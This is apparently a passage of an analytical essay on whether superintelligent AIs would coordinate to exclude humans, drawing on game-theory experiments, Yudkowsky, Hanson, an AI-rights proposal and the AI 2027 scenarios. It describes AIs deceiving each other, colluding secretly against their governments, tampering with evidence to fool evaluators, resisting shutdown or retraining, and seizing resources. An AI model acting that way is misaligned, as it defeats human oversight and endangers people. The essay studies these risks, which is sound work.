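The experiments nearest to Yudkowsky's mechanism let language models write programs that can read one another. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether models understand such programs. They showed the models 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when they hid the strategies' names, and 84% when they scrambled nearly every name in the code. That would be accurate enough for the dilemma in which betrayal wins 5 and mutual cooperation wins 3, but not for one in which betrayal wins 100. Newer models are probably better, though reading a short strategy is much easier than reading another AI.

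They then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs that played each other. Each match had ten stages, and before each new stage the agents could read their opponent's previous program and rewrite their own. The researchers told some agents just to maximize their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents. In a simulated population where successful types spread, both honest cooperators and deceivers could become established in the prisoner's dilemma. In a second game, where players move around a grid collecting coins, the agents told just to maximize their score took over.

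The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents found that simple strategies such as tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, worked nearly as well as more elaborate ones. So most of the cooperation in these games came from repeated play, as it does between the two shops. The agents could read each other's programs in full, but the experiment did not include formal proofs of what those programs would do.

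## Whether humans would be left out of the agreement

Superintelligences that can make and keep bargains with one another could still include people in those bargains. In point 34 of the MIRI edition, Yudkowsky argues that people would be left out because they cannot reason reliably about the AIs' code.

This obstacle applies in both directions. If an AI promised to leave Earth alone and offered its code as evidence, people could not tell from the code whether it would keep its word. They therefore could not credibly offer to cooperate only with a sincere AI. They would treat a trustworthy AI and a good liar the same way, so the AI would gain nothing by being trustworthy. Humans would be in the position of the program that always cooperates, which PrudentBot exploits.

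But people make deals every day without reading anyone's mind. A customer pays a shopkeeper and walks out with the goods, and neither has to trust the other for more than a few seconds. Point 34 does not rule out such exchanges, but it counts against deals in which one side delivers now and the other has to keep its promise for a very long time. A deal for human survival would be like that, because people would help the AIs early on and the AIs would have to spare them indefinitely. The AIs would need a continuing reason to do so, such as a use for people, concern for them, or fear of the consequences of breaking the deal.

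### What people could offer a superintelligence

In the follow-up session to the Bankless episode, Adams asked whether AIs might treat people as people treat animals, mostly by ignoring them. According to the *Transcript*, Yudkowsky replied that people keep cows because cows turn grass into meat and nobody can yet design a replacement from scratch. He expects superintelligences to be better designers than natural selection, so they would not need humans the way humans need cows. An AI might at first get people to do physical work for it, but he called people "glacially slow" and said it would want its own faster machinery. People would therefore have the most bargaining power early on, and any promise they obtained then would have to hold after they stopped being useful.

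Adams also asked why an AI would not fly away and leave people alone. Yudkowsky said that it could if it wanted to, but that using up the readily available energy on Earth's surface would let it colonize the universe slightly sooner. He agreed that an AI would have to care about people only "by a very tiny fraction" to spare them, but he thinks making it care that much is no easier than making it care completely, just as a computer that runs Windows 11 only a tiny fraction of the time still needs somebody to write all of Windows 11.

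The comparison is reasonable for care that developers try to put in on purpose, but less convincing for care that arises as a by-product of training on human writing. A commenter under the *Transcript* argued that giving a language model a humane character might well make it care that much, although the model could later lose this by altering itself or building a successor. Having many AIs would also help. If each of 20 AIs had an independent 5% chance of caring slightly about people, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did, and it could bargain on people's behalf. But the chances would not be independent for AIs trained in similar ways, so the true figure could be much closer to 5%.

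In 2024, Yudkowsky answered people who expect superintelligences to leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, he imagines AIs surrounding the Sun with energy collectors. Leaving a gap to let sunlight reach Earth would reduce the energy they collect by about one part in 2.2 billion. For Bernard Arnault, a businessman with $170 billion, the same fraction is about $77, and he does not send $77 to everyone who wants it. Yudkowsky stresses that he is claiming only that being rich does not by itself give Arnault a reason to spend the $77. Arnault could easily spend that much on something he wanted.

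The essay also takes up the hope that people could pay for their sunlight by trading. Economists have long known that a country can gain from trade with another that is worse at producing everything, a principle called comparative advantage. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either. If each country makes 30 hot dogs and 30 buns for itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia instead makes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

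The calculation compares trading with not trading, but leaves out the possibility that Freedonia takes Sylvania's land and farms it more productively. Yudkowsky points out that horses could still work after cars arrived, but their work did not always pay for their hay. Europeans who reached the Americas could have traded peacefully with the inhabitants, but they could often get more by taking the land. He estimates that keeping everyone alive takes about 800 gigawatts, or 100 watts per person, a fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth. Selfish AIs would still take that energy if it was worth more to them than anything people produced with it, unless taking it had some other drawback.

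### Hanson's retirees

Hanson argues that AIs would put their own property at risk by taking people's property, even if people were no longer useful. On Bankless, he described a future in which AIs with diverging goals do most of the work and people "basically have to retire" and live on their savings. He compared these people to today's retirees, who he thinks could not physically stop workers from killing them and taking their property. But the same institutions protect everyone's property, so if workers robbed the retirees, he said, "we would each have to wonder who's next".

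AIs that rely on law to keep the peace among themselves would have a selfish reason to leave human property alone. People would not have to read the AIs' code, because each AI would uphold the law for its own protection. A single all-powerful AI would have no such reason. Hanson sees this as the main danger in Yudkowsky's scenario, more than the AI's strange goals.

The argument depends on how much each AI fears that the others will later turn on it. Suppose 20 AIs hold 4.75 units of resources each and humanity holds 5, for a total of 100. If the AIs seize the human share and divide it equally, each has 5. But the seizure sets a precedent, and each AI now has some added probability p of later losing everything to the others. Its expected share is 5 × (1 − p), which is more than 4.75 only if p is below 5%. An AI that thinks the added risk is 10% expects 4.5 and would do better to leave people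 alone.

With an equal division, the threshold equals the human share of the total. If people held only 0.1% of all resources, an added risk above 0.1% would deter the AIs. For Earth's share of the sunlight, the threshold is about one in 2.2 billion. Arnault risks nothing by keeping his $77, but AIs that took Earth's sunlight might start a fight among themselves, and even a minute chance of that could outweigh the gain.

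Leaving people alone could also be risky, because people who built 20 superintelligences might build another. If that gave each AI a 3% chance of losing everything, leaving people alone would be worth about 4.61 units to it, and seizure would be the better choice whenever its own risk of losing everything was less than about 8%.

Hanson expects the risk from breaking the rules to be high. But if the AIs can verify one another's promises, as in the proofs of cooperation between programs, they could agree to respect the property of the 20 signatories and nobody else. Each could check that the others would keep the agreement after the seizure, so none would have to worry about being the next target. The risk would then fall toward zero, and even a very small gain would make the seizure worthwhile.

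Human safety therefore depends on how well the AIs can coordinate. They must coordinate well enough to avoid war, which would probably kill people too, but not so well that they can safely replace the peace agreement with one that excludes humans. Human law falls between these extremes. It keeps order fairly well, but a government that robs one group cannot prove to the others that it will stop there. AIs might begin with similar institutions and later find ways to coordinate better.

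The comparison with retirees is also weak because workers expect to grow old themselves, and many retirees are their parents, whereas no AI expects to become a human. European settlers enforced property rights among themselves while they took land from Native Americans, and few of them concluded that they would be next. When the line between insiders and outsiders is clear enough, insiders can safely seize what outsiders own, even without verified promises.

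Hanson doubts that coalitions would divide humans from AIs. He told Bankless that people form coalitions by age, sex, ethnicity or profession, and that in a company the engineers might fight the marketers. Humans against robots is one more possible division, and it would have to compete with the others. People and AIs who are good with words might unite against those who are good with shapes. He added that political coalitions are unstable because a new one can always form and break up the old.

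One of the hosts answered that people have a long history of racism and usually fight over resources, and that a new kind of being that multiplied and used up those resources would give people "a pretty easy dividing line". Hanson replied that the most advanced AIs, the language models, were also the most humanlike, and that people would start adding machine parts to themselves.

Rivalry among the AIs would help people more if the AIs were unequal. The weakest of the 20 might defend human property to protect itself, fearing that the others would treat it next as they had treated humanity. But unstable coalitions would make it as hard for people to keep their allies as for AIs to stay united against people. Coalitions are unstable partly because partners can leave for a better offer, and AIs that could make verifiable, binding promises could prevent that.

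### Trade under contract law

People might do better if AIs had something to lose by attacking them. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. Peter Salib is a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein is a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong. They focus mainly on AIs that are at least as capable as humans and have goals somewhat different from ours.

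Under current law, a company owns its AI and can switch it off or retrain it. The company has good reason to do so if the AI shares only 40% of its goals and a replacement would share 80%. The AI then has reason to resist, and its resistance gives people even more reason to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma in which defecting means disabling the other side.

They do not think a single peace treaty would solve the problem, because if either side broke it, nobody would be left to sue. Legal penalties would do little to deter the AI, since it already expects people to switch it off. A right not to be switched off would also fail, because people could not credibly promise to keep honoring it as AIs became more capable.

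Small contracts avoid these difficulties. An AI might sell people a cure for a cancer in return for computing power to use for its own purposes. A court can enforce a bargain of that size, and both sides gain from it. After many such bargains, each side stands to lose a valuable trading partner if it attacks. People already trade this way with corporations, which have their own goals and hold the same three rights.

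This is a practical answer to point 34, since people can judge an AI by what it delivers instead of by its code. But it works only while the trade is valuable. Suppose an AI gains 2 units a year by trading with people and could seize 20 units by destroying them. Ignoring interest, peace is worth more to the AI if it expects the trade to last more than 10 years. If people's work became worth only 0.1 units a year, the trade would have to last more than 200 years.

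Salib and Goldstein think people could have something to sell for much longer than many expect. People may stay better than AIs at some valuable tasks, and may have a comparative advantage even after AIs surpass them at those tasks. The obvious objection is Yudkowsky's point about horses, that comparative advantage does not guarantee that a worker earns enough to live on. Courts would also have to be able to enforce their judgments against AIs. The proposal is therefore most promising while people and AIs are roughly matched in power. Salib and Goldstein say that these rights are "not a panacea".

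### Deals in two scenarios

Two detailed scenarios describe AIs making their own agreement, with very different results for people. In one ending of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), the United States and China keep racing to build more capable AIs, and both end up with misaligned superintelligences and enormous arsenals. The AIs help negotiate an apparent peace treaty that is really a compromise between the two AIs. A new AI, Consensus-1, inherits the goals of both and kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030.

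The governments in this story believe they are parties to the agreement. They rely on their AIs to negotiate it and check the result, so the AIs can secretly reach a second agreement alongside the written one. The story draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, so it is more carefully considered than an ordinary thought experiment, but it is still only one possible course of events.

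A follow-up published in 2026, *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, changes the parties to the negotiation. Two misaligned AIs, Agent-4 and Deep-2, face an aligned American one, Elara-3. The misaligned AIs have biological weapons and influence over several countries' armed forces, but they put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%. They offer to leave Earth alone in return for most of space. Deep-2 gets 50% of space, Agent-4 gets 25%, and Elara-3 holds the other 25% for the United States and its allies.

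The misaligned AIs get three quarters of space, although they would probably lose a war. They know Elara-3 wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause and would accept a smaller share to be safe. To enforce the deal, the three AIs design their own version of Consensus-1, which runs on special chips. Until enough of these chips exist, the countries shut down about 90% of the world's computing power for AI.

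No one in the United States or China can read superintelligent code. Elara-3 tells the White House about the division of space, and the White House approves it. Deep-2 doesn't tell the Chinese government, which later falls. An aligned AI can therefore get people included in an agreement they cannot check, but they have to know which AI to trust. Earlier in the story, American officials have Elara-3 and Agent-4 test each other, and Agent-4 tampers with the evidence so well that human scientists find the results ambiguous.

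### Losing influence without any agreement

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their future without a secret deal, a hostile AI or a sudden leap in ability. Companies and governments now have to pay attention to people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AIs take over these roles, an organization that keeps people in charge may fall behind one that does not. Each step makes sense to whoever takes it, but together they leave people with little influence over the economy or the state.

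This is a serious problem for the balance argument because in this case competition itself causes the harm. Several evenly matched AIs could check one another perfectly and still push people aside, just as competition among car makers did not protect horses. Hanson accepts much of this. He told Bankless that economics does not guarantee that nobody will kill you and that people "could suffer like the way horses did". He hopes the change will be lawful and that people will keep their savings.

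Savings might not be enough to protect people. Suppose people keep their 5 units out of 100 while the AIs' 95 units double every year. After 10 years, people still have their 5 units, but these are only about 0.005% of the total. They could live well if food, land and energy stayed cheap, but they would have to bid against far richer AIs for all three. They could also lose their property legally, if legislatures that no longer needed their support raised taxes on it. Hanson's retirees are safe only as long as the law protects them, and present-day retirees can vote to keep that protection.

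A gradual decline would at least leave people time to react. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios and points out that they all assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. People who saw their jobs and influence disappearing might restrict AI or tax its owners while they still could. But they would first have to agree among themselves, and any country that held back would worry about those that did not.
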